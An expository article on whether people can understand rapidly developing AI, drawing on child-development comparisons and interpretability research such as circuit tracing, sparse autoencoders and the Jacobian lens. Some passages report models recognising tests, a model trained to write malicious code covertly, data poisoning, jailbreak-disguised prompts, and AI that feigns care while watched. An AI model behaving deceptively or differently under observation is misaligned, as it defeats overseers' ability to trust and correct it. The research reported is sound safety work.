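
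### Pace as a choice

One objection to the speed argument is that people decide how fast these systems change. A developer can keep a model in use for longer, postpone the next one or switch off learning after release. The software company could have merged only as many changes as its staff could review. He and colleagues recommend that companies take the milder steps of setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go without human review.

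Two proposals from 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, apply the same idea to the development of the most capable models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the second, an essay, in September. He calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

In the illustrative model, if the system doubled every two years instead of every year, people would understand 15% of it after two years, 12.5% after four and about 9% after six, compared with 1% after six years at the original pace. The share would still fall in the end, because study at a steady rate can't keep up with any constant rate of doubling. A complete pause would help more the earlier it came. After three years at the original pace, people would need four years without growth to get back from 5% to 10%. After five years,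 they would need 26. A slowdown gives people more time, but what they do with it matters more. If they find general rules, or build tools that make study faster, they may not need to slow down again.

The usual reply is that competition leaves developers with little choice. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, and they may be less careful. Epoch's figures partly support this. The leading models are a fraction of a point apart and the median stay in first place is seven weeks, so a company that held back its next model for two months could easily lose the lead. A company can lose first place on an index without losing customers, but one that expects to lose both has a reason not to stop.

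This reply gives a reason why one company might be unable to slow down safely, but it doesn't rule out all of them slowing down together. Amodei's calls for coordination and international cooperation are attempts to remove this obstacle. They may fail, since companies and governments would have to trust one another or check that everyone was complying. Even then, the limit would be a practical one, because it would come from how people compete rather than from the kind of minds they have, though no single company or research group could remove it.

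## Comparisons with children growing up from infancy

A child's brain also changes too fast for anyone to follow it connection by connection, yet most parents understand their children fairly well. Some writers say that an AI system grows up much faster than a child, which seems to support the argument that AI changes too fast for people to understand. Others suggest that people can know a mind by raising it. More pessimistic writers compare people to the child and the AI to the adult.

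### Twenty years against a few months

A newborn's brain is more developed than the baby's behaviour suggests. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, report that most of its structures already have their neurons and that the wiring between regions is much like an adult's. During the first year, the brain forms many synapses and coats its long fibres in myelin, an insulation that speeds up signals. It later removes many of those synapses in a process called pruning, which continues through childhood and adolescence. These changes take around twenty years in total.

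Training a large language model takes weeks or months. If it takes three months, growing up to age 20 takes 80 times as long, but the two processes are not much alike. A brain builds and discards connections, while a typical network has all its connections from the start and training only changes their strengths.

It is also unclear when the comparison should start, because a network begins with more or less random weights and a newborn doesn't. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that training a language model is a very fast kind of evolution and that "learning" is the wrong word for it. On that view, the three months of training correspond to the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the newborn brain, and 80 to 1 is a huge underestimate.

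Slow development has not been enough to make children's brains understandable. Children take two decades to grow up, and neuroscientists have had many of them to study, but they still can't explain in detail how a child recognises a face. The cases aren't equal, because researchers have much better access to a network than to a brain. Still, developing at a child's pace would not by itself make an AI system understandable.

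### Words heard and words read

Judged by the number of words they take in, children seem to learn faster than language models. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear at most about a million words a month. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. Children in homes with little conversation hear about a tenth of the maximum, and they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

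Frank puts the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 500 billion tokens. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how much data AI needs, gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for recent leading models.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million |
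| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Recent leading models | tens to hundreds of trillions |

A person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to *Brains over Bots* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics press release about a paper by Caroline Rowland and colleagues. The press release doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure is probably the time a person would need to hear as many words as the model was trained on. At a million words a month, a person would hear about 1.1 trillion words in 92,000 years, which is a plausible amount of training text for a chatbot. The figure can't mean that ChatGPT learns slowly in clock time, because a model that processed 20 trillion tokens in three months would process about 2.6 million a second, while a child who hears a million words a month hears one every two or three seconds.

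So the model learns faster than the child but needs more words to do it. Frank offers three possible reasons why the child needs fewer: evolution may have prepared the brain for what it has to learn, the senses connect words to things, and adults talk with children about what is going on around them. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Gert Westermann, one of Rowland's co-authors, stresses that children take an active part in their learning. Christiansen (2025) also treats interaction as the crucial difference, though he notes that developers now add a training stage that uses human feedback. Frank warns that some of the gap may come from the tests, because psychologists give children simple tasks and plenty of help, while developers often test models on complicated reasoning.

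Counting words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. The child learns more than the model from less language, but not from less data overall. If the senses deliver a billion bits a second, the earlier estimate for adults, a child takes in about 8 petabytes over five years at ten waking hours a day. Twenty trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, come to 80 terabytes, a hundredth as much. Most of the sensory stream is repetition, so this comparison overstates the model's efficiency about as much as the word count overstates the child's.

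None of these figures measures how much new there is to understand about a system each month, which is what the speed argument depends on. If a model needs thousands of sentences to learn what a child learns from one, most of the sentences it reads change it very little, so its reading speed overstates how fast it changes.

### Infancy as pre-training

Cusack and colleagues propose that a baby's helpless months serve the same purpose as pre-training, the first stage of a large AI model's training, in which it only learns to predict its own input. Pre-training produces a foundation model, which developers can then adapt to many jobs with little extra data.

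A horse walks on its first day and a child at about a year. Cusack and colleagues argue that an immature brain does not explain the difference. A comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal shows that the events happen in much the same order in each species, and that human birth falls relatively late in the sequence. Brain scans of newborns also show working networks for hearing, sight and movement. Cusack and colleagues therefore reject the older explanation that human babies are born early, while the brain is still immature, because they have large heads and their mothers have narrow pelvises.

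The researchers argue by elimination that young infants can learn by finding patterns in what they see and hear. Before about eight months, infants know too few words to learn from labels and can do too little to learn much from the results of their actions, but they see and hear plenty. In a similar example from machine learning, a simulated agent that has learned to walk by trial and error has to start again to learn another movement, while one that first watches without acting can adapt to many tasks.

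Cusack and colleagues name evidence that could count against this hypothesis. Macaques have a shorter helpless period than people but seem to represent what they see in a similar way. A study of children's brains described by The Decoder gives the hypothesis some support. Older children and adults showed brain activity resembling that of a trained language model, while activity in two- to five-year-olds was more like that of the model before training. However, Cusack and colleagues estimate that training a large model takes thousands of times as much energy as a baby gets from food in its first year (270,000 calories, or about 300 kilowatt-hours).

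If the hypothesis is right, infants and language models share a method of learning. But people couldn't work out from this what a particular infant or model had learned, because two children who learn the same way can grow up speaking different languages, one Finnish and the other Tamil.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising an AI system is as old as the field. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he estimated that it might need a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would have needed fifty years. He suggested writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages. (The scans of newborns suggest that the notebook arrives with a good deal already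 printed in it.)

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what it would do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where a programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine whose basic design had already been shown to work.

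Turing's description of the teacher fits today's developers of large models well. He separated predicting a machine's behaviour from knowing its mechanism decades before anyone trained a large language model. He did not treat the teacher's ignorance as a reason against building the machine, but he was thinking of a machine that plays a parlour game, where a surprise does no harm.

### Simple rules and complicated results

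Turing's teacher does understand one thing, which is how the pupil learns. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that this may be the best understanding available, for networks and brains alike. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code, and students who take a course can understand those lines.
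2. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network, with every weight and every operation, but nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.
3. As far as anyone knows, people understand something only if they have a compact description of it.
4. A network that performs as well as a person must contain a great deal of information about the world, and most of that information can't be compressed.
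5. The trained network therefore probably has no compact description, although the rules that produced it do.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the third and fourth steps with games. A player who follows three rules will never lose at noughts and crosses, even though 255,168 different games are possible. Go players have tried for centuries to write down the principles of good play, but their books don't produce champions. They describe the rules of good play in Go as having a long tail, meaning that after someone learns the most useful handful, the rest still matter a lot. Even if players consider only 100 moves at each of 800 turns, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and a discovery that ruled out half of them would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

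Recognising objects similarly draws on many facts that cannot be derived from a general principle. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song is about red ones. They have comparable knowledge of perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not easily reduce these networks below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could interpret the smaller networks either.

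They also reject the hopeful comparison with a gas, because gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and may still be affected by events as far back as birth.

The division between short rules and a long record of the world matches the formula given earlier, in which a network's weights take no more information to specify than the code, the data and the seed together. The division is also useful in practice, because an engineer can change the training code to build a better network but can do little with the weights alone except run them.

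The weakest step is from the fourth to the fifth. A national library contains more than anyone could compress or remember, but a librarian can understand the catalogue and explain how a reader's request leads to a book. Similarly, a network could store millions of facts about balloons and everything else using a mechanism that people could describe briefly. The argument shows that nobody can give a short account of everything the network stores, but it leaves open whether there is a short account of how the network uses it, which matters more to someone who wants to predict or correct the network.

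Knowing the rules is also not enough to tell whether a network is safe. Suppose a company trains two networks with identical code, but somebody has slipped a few thousand harmful documents into the data for one of them. Even a person who understands the code perfectly would have to test the networks, look inside them or search the data to find out which one is dangerous.

Lillicrap and Kording qualify their argument by admitting that people have often achieved what looked impossible, and that researchers may eventually find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. As a demanding test of such a language, they suggest that an engineer who knew it should be able to write a good Go-playing network directly, without training it. They also allow that understanding a trained network may be impossible, or that only some future superhuman AI may manage it, and they recommend looking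 for a proof of impossibility. In 2019, they wrote that no existing method gave anyone a good understanding of networks such as GPT-2. The next section covers whether later work on finished models has changed this.

### Following a network through its training

One group of researchers has taken up the suggestion to study how networks learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes their field, developmental interpretability, as an attempt to explain the training process itself. Researchers apply the same measurements to a series of checkpoints to find when a new ability or mechanism appears. They ask whether abilities arrive gradually or in sudden transitions, and what has to be in place first. Some use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how the set of good solutions changes shape as a network learns. The survey mentions a measure of a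 model's effective complexity that helps them detect transitions and compare two models with the same training loss.

The best-known result concerns copying. If a text has mentioned "Geoffrey Hinton" once and the word "Geoffrey" comes up again, the next word is probably "Hinton". A very simple language model can't use the earlier passage to predict this, because it relies only on which words tend to follow which in general. Larger models develop a circuit, a group of parts that work together, which finds the previous occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. This works even for names that weren't in the model's training data, so the circuit is applying a general procedure, not retrieving a stored fact. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the circuit's formation a critical milestone, because much of a model's ability to learn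 from the text in front of it depends on it.

This is a small counterexample to the idea that everything a network learns is as particular as the facts about balloons. Researchers can state the procedure in a sentence and look for the stage of training at which it forms. Unlike parents, they can also go back to an earlier stage, change what the network reads next and see whether the ability still develops. But in this case they knew what they were looking for, and a series of checkpoints doesn't identify abilities that nobody has thought to measure.

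### Why parents understand their children

Parents know nothing about their children's synapses and very little about how those synapses change. But they can often tell when a child is lying, what will calm her down and why she doesn't want to go to school. If understanding someone means knowing what would change their behaviour and why, parents can understand their children without neuroscience.

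Much of parents' understanding of their children comes from a shared nature. A father who sees his daughter fall and cry doesn't have to work out what is wrong, because he has fallen over too. He can use his own mind as a model of hers. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that if a lion could speak we couldn't understand it, and says the same of a superintelligence that explained itself. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and language models are less foreign than lions in at least one respect, since they learn from what people have written. But learning this way makes their words weaker evidence of what is going on inside them. When a child says she is frightened, her parents have good reason to think she is in the state they would be in if they said it. A model trained on millions of such sentences could produce another one whatever its internal state.

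Being human doesn't show people how other people's minds work, or even their own. Yampolskiy points to experiments on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. These patients often invent explanations for things they have just done. Healthy people can't explain how they recognise faces. Being human does help parents make good guesses about a child's feelings and motives, which is mostly what they need.

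Slow growth also helps parents understand a child. Her abilities develop over years in a familiar order, and she tells clumsy lies long before she tells good ones, so her parents have time to adjust. They also know her for years, at home and at school, ill and well, and remember what happened to her. A model's developers have months to get to know it, and nobody has read all of the trillions of words it was trained on. Its users may get a new model before they are used to the old one.

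Records and repetition can partly substitute for slow growth and long acquaintance. Checkpoints let researchers replay a model's development slowly, and millions of people may talk to the same model in its first week. A developer can also put one question to a thousand identical copies, each with no memory of the others, which no parent can do with a child. There is no obvious substitute for the nature that parents and children share. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton has called AI a "cute tiger cub" and warned that its owner should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him once it has grown up. Even an owner who has fed the cub since birth and knows its habits perfectly has only known it while it was small.

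### The five-year-old's question

Yampolskiy compares people, rather than the AI, to children. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, he says, adults don't talk about DNA and fertilisation. They say that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together in the mother's tummy. A younger child may hear about a stork or a baby shop. Or the adult may give an answer so technical that the child is satisfied without understanding anything. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult would be similar or larger, so its explanations would also be simplified, false or incomprehensible.

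The answer that babies come from a seed and an egg is incomplete but true, and a child who believes it can draw correct conclusions, such as that a baby has two parents. The stork story supports only false conclusions. If a superintelligence gave people incomplete but true explanations, they would be in roughly the position of a patient whose doctor explains an operation well. But a five-year-old can't tell which kind of answer she has been given.

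Adults have more ways than a five-year-old to find out whether they are being told the truth. They can ask several systems the same question, check whether an explanation predicts what happens next, and keep a record of which sources have misled them. These methods won't expose every falsehood, particularly if the system has information about them. A five-year-old also grows up and learns the full story, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that people facing a superintelligence will.

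Yampolskiy suggests that some explanations would be out of people's reach because they involve concepts that require an IQ above 250, a score nobody has ever achieved. But an IQ score is a rank among people. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. A normal curve puts about one person in 10²³ there, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The absence of such people follows from how the scale works and isn't evidence about which concepts would require an IQ that high.

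### The playground and the mother

In a talk in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton asked his audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them (Fox Business, *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*). The adult stands for people and the children for AI. If the children were smarter than the adult, he said, it wouldn't be very hard for them to get around the adult. He also reversed the roles, predicting that AI could control people as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to do something (Shibu, 2025).

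Understanding plays only a small part in whether three-year-olds are safe from a manipulative adult. Teaching them how neurons work wouldn't help, because they still couldn't foresee what he would do, check what he tells them or make him stop. Three-year-olds are reasonably safe in playgrounds because other adults vet and watch the staff. Hinton's comparison leaves these other adults out, and it isn't clear who would vet and watch a superintelligence.

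His proposed solution also draws on childhood. He said in the same talk that the only model we have of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He wants developers to give AI systems something like a maternal instinct. A superintelligent mother could remove the instinct, but he expects most wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want their children to die. Zhao (2025), who interviewed him, reports that he wants this care to be unconditional. He thinks that if one AI mother went wrong, it would take other AI mothers to restrain her.

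The baby in this comparison understands nothing about its mother. It cries and she comes, because she cares whether it is hungry. If Hinton is right that this counts as control, the weaker party gets what it needs without understanding the stronger one, which is a problem for the oversight premise. But the control is narrow, and "influence" would be a better word. A baby can get milk and attention, but it has no say in where the family lives, and its mother decides what is good for it. Hinton's claim that there is no other model is also too strong, since clients regularly direct lawyers who are cleverer than they are. The gap there is small, though, and the client can go to another lawyer.

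Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that Hinton's proposal rests on a dated idea of motherhood, and that people need governance and accountability from AI instead. The first complaint is fair, but the proposal would be much the same if Hinton had spoken of devoted parents. The second is more damaging, because some parents neglect or harm their children and a baby has no remedy, which is why societies don't rely on instinct alone to protect children. But Hinton has also called for more regulation of AI companies, so he isn't asking people to choose between maternal instinct and governance.

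Evolution gave mothers their instincts, but nobody knows how to give an AI system a lasting concern for people. Developers who tried would also have to check whether the system's concern was real, which a baby never has to do with its mother. A system that cared about people and one that had only learned to sound caring might behave identically for as long as people were watching. Developers would need either tests that a system that was only pretending would fail or a way to recognise care inside the network.

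## What researchers have understood inside large networks

Interpretability researchers look inside a network for signs of care, or of anything else, and try to explain its behaviour from its weights and activations. Their work is the best test of the claim that nobody could ever understand a large network. If they find a short, accurate explanation of something a network does, the claim is false for that behaviour. Repeated failure would make the claim more plausible but would not prove it.

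### A chip that engineers already understand

People who have a network's file can see every number in it. Jonas and Kording tested how much that kind of access helps people understand a system (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017). They took a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and other early home computers, and studied it as neuroscientists study a brain. Another team had already photographed the silicon under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written an exact simulator. This let Jonas and Kording record the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes a second, while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

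Researchers removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three of the video games they tested. The other 385 mattered to only one or two games. Each transistor does a small part of some simple operation, such as adding two digits, but a careless researcher might have concluded from these results that some transistors specialise in Donkey Kong.

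Other methods found equally misleading patterns. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, although they had no direct role in brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical test of which parts influence which found some of the connections but missed others. Another method reduced the recordings to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of the methods produced the explanation an engineering student would give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that adds them, and stores the result.

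The experiment shows that researchers can have full access to a system without understanding it, but it doesn't support the claim that some systems are beyond human minds. The chip is tiny by modern standards, and people designed it and can understand it, so the methods' failure was a practical limit. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who knew about binary numbers could have looked for an adding circuit. Researchers who study AI networks can easily choose simple inputs, but they have no textbook that lists the circuits to look for.

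### Why single neurons are hard to read

According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), many of the individual units, or neurons, in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

A small invented example shows how this can work. Suppose that a network has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent three concepts. It could give each concept its own pattern:

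| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Bridges | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesdays | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the concept's pattern and adds up the results. A text about dogs produces the activations 1 and 0, so dogs score 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5 each. If the layer ignores negative scores, it detects only dogs. A text about dogs and bridges produces the sum of their patterns, 0.5 and 0.87. Dogs and bridges then score about 0.5 each and Tuesdays score −1, so the layer still detects the right concepts. But the patterns for all three concepts add up to zero, so the layer can't distinguish a text about all three from a text about none of them.

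Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once, which is usually the case because any one sentence covers very few of the possible topics. A network with thousands of neurons can hold far more patterns than neurons, and the patterns interfere with one another less. But superposition makes the network harder for people to read. In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so its activation alone doesn't identify any of them.

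### Extracting features

If concepts are patterns across neurons, researchers have to find the patterns. The most popular method is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on, and describes each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on say how strongly each pattern is present. Training minimises

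‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty for active patterns)

where x̂ is the sum of patterns and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes most of the a's to zero, since a description that used every pattern at once would be no easier to read than the neurons. Researchers call the patterns features. To label one, they look at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and work out what the passages have in common.

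Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a transcoder, which predicts a block of neurons' output from its input, so its features can stand in for the neurons in a calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a dictionary of 30 million features, of which only around a hundred are active at each token.

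### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't explain an answer until somebody works out how the features affect one another. Anthropic's researchers do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. They build it as follows:

1. They run the prompt through the model and record its activations.
2. They replace the model's neurons with transcoder features. The features don't reproduce the activations exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the features have missed.
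3. They hold attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one position in the text to another.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3.
5. They remove the features and connections that have little effect on the output, and group similar features by hand.
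6. They test the resulting explanation by changing activations in the original model.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which could reach the same answer by a different route.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. But in the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. The two groups together activate features that favour the word "Austin". The researchers then intervened in the original model:

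| Intervention | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives something other than a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does work out the state first, although it also uses some shortcut reasoning. Anyone who has followed the example could guess what would happen if they put in the features for another state. They would know what would change the answer and why, which is how a mechanic understands an engine.

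Researchers also found that a language model can plan a rhyme before writing the line, even though it produces one token at a time. Given a first line that ended "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, the probabilities of the final word changed only if they did this at the line break. They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined. The model may not plan the others, or the dictionary may lack features for the planned words.

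### What the tracing leaves out

These results show that people can understand some of what happens inside a large network, but they cover very little of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Other groups have been able to check the method, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

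Each explanation also takes a lot of work. The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Somebody then has to find the important paths to explain a single token. The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one place to another, because the method holds attention fixed.

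Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the features could replace the neurons without error nodes. They used a small model with 18 layers and excluded tokens that it predicted easily or incorrectly. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the remaining cases. The match improved as they added features, up to 10 million, which suggests that part of the mismatch is a practical limit. But the improvement came from adding features for the same small model, so it doesn't show that a larger model would be equally easy to describe.

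### Doubts about the dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting prompts from users with harmful intentions. Some of these prompts were disguised by jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The hardest test used jailbreaks and sources of prompts that were absent from the detectors' training data.

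The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature from the autoencoder worked well even on the training examples. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding useful information.

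The autoencoders had one success, though it counted against them in the comparison. They revealed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before comparing the methods. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods spotted such flaws in data about as well. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though they still consider them useful for exploring unexplained failures. They also doubt that a network contains a single set of true concepts.

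Researchers have no list of the concepts in a real network to check their results against, but they can build artificial data from features they have chosen themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in such a test. Lillicrap and Kording hoped for an intermediate language in which people could describe trained networks. A dictionary that misses 91% of the features in an artificial test is a poor candidate for that language, although the task may be easier or harder with real activations.

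The DeepMind result also shows that detecting something in a network is easier than explaining the network. A linear probe can detect that a model represents a request as harmful, but researchers must first know what to look for and collect examples of it. The probe doesn't show how the model formed that representation or what the model will do next.

### Words a model has not said

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach. They used the model's own vocabulary as the dictionary and asked which words the activations at a given point make the model more likely to say, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is based on the average effect of a small change in the activations of layer ℓ, written h, on the activations of the final layer:

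J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

They averaged over a thousand texts so that the result would reflect what an activation generally leads the model to say. Multiplying h by J gives an estimate of the final activations, and the model's usual last step turns this estimate into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

The lists can show calculations that never appear in the output. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby.

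The part of the activations that the lens can read accounts for at most 10% of their variation at any layer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words the lens produces are mostly meaningless. But the readable part can still have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split patterns for whole concepts into a readable and an unreadable part, and the readable part held only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping in a new concept's readable part brought that concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the unreadable part. When they suppressed the readable part, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

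For safety research, the lens is most useful when it shows words that a model has a reason to leave out of its output. In some behavioural tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Suppressing these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". This is some progress towards telling real care from a convincing imitation, though the researchers already knew that this model was malicious.

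The lens is less useful against the closure argument, the claim that AI systems use concepts that people can't form. It can produce only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it would never display a concept for which people have no word. But it also misses some concepts that people do have, so its failure to read something doesn't prove that people can't understand it. When the model had to continue a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense although the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear if the model was asked when the events happened. The model was evidently using an ordinary grammatical concept in a form that the lens couldn't read.

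### How much has anyone explained?

The published figures measure different things:

| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which tracing gave satisfying insight | about 25% | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Next tokens that the replacement for a small model got the same as the original | 50% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| True features recovered from artificial data | 9% | Korznikov and colleagues |
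| Variation in activations that the Jacobian lens can read | at most 10% | Gurnee and colleagues |

None of these is the percentage of a model's behaviour that people understand. The first depends on what satisfied the researchers. The second measures whether two systems agree, but they could agree for different reasons, and a person might understand neither system. The last describes the activations rather than the behaviour, and the concept-swapping experiment shows how much the two can differ. Researchers can partly explain selected behaviours of large models, but most of what happens inside those models has no explanation yet.

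It is less clear whether larger models are harder to explain. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models of different sizes to hold something in mind, the right word tended to appear in the lens more often for the larger ones. This might mean larger models are easier to read in this respect, or only that they are better at following the instruction. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that every kind of reading gets harder as models grow.

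### Why finding circuits can be hard for any machine

Some of the difficulty may come from the task itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats the search for a circuit as a mathematical problem. Given a network, an input and a maximum size, the problem is to find a set of neurons within that size that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are switched off.

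Trying every set would take far too long. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need roughly 40 trillion years. Each extra neuron doubles the time. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. The problem remains hard even if the network has few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. The researchers get similar results for other questions, such as which neurons are part of every circuit that can produce a behaviour.

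The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, not just one. A method that finds a circuit for a few hundred known inputs solves only the easier problem, which may explain why circuits that pass researchers' tests often fail on other inputs.

A less ambitious version of the problem is easy to solve. The goal is to find a set of neurons that gives the right output, and to identify one neuron that the set needs to do so. Someone could do both by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changed. The last neuron switched off is indispensable to the set that was active just before. For 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 steps. The set may include many neurons that contribute nothing, but it is still useful to someone who wants to know where to intervene. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that when popular automatic methods succeed, it is because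 they are really solving problems like this one.

These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of every standard language model. The researchers suggest converting some of the hard problems into a well-studied one from logic, which existing programs often handle reasonably well.

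Like Rice's theorem, these results limit computers as much as people. A superintelligent machine looking for the smallest circuit in an arbitrary large network would face the same rapidly growing number of possibilities. The results show how hard it is to find a short explanation, not whether one exists or whether people could follow it. For a single input, anyone can check a proposed circuit by switching off everything else and running the network once. A machine could therefore do the long search, and people could check what it finds.

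### Handing the study to AI systems

Interpretability research already needs more labour than people can supply. Spending one minute reading the label of each feature in the 30-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels and score how well they fit. Letting AI systems choose the experiments, run them and write up the results is a natural next step.

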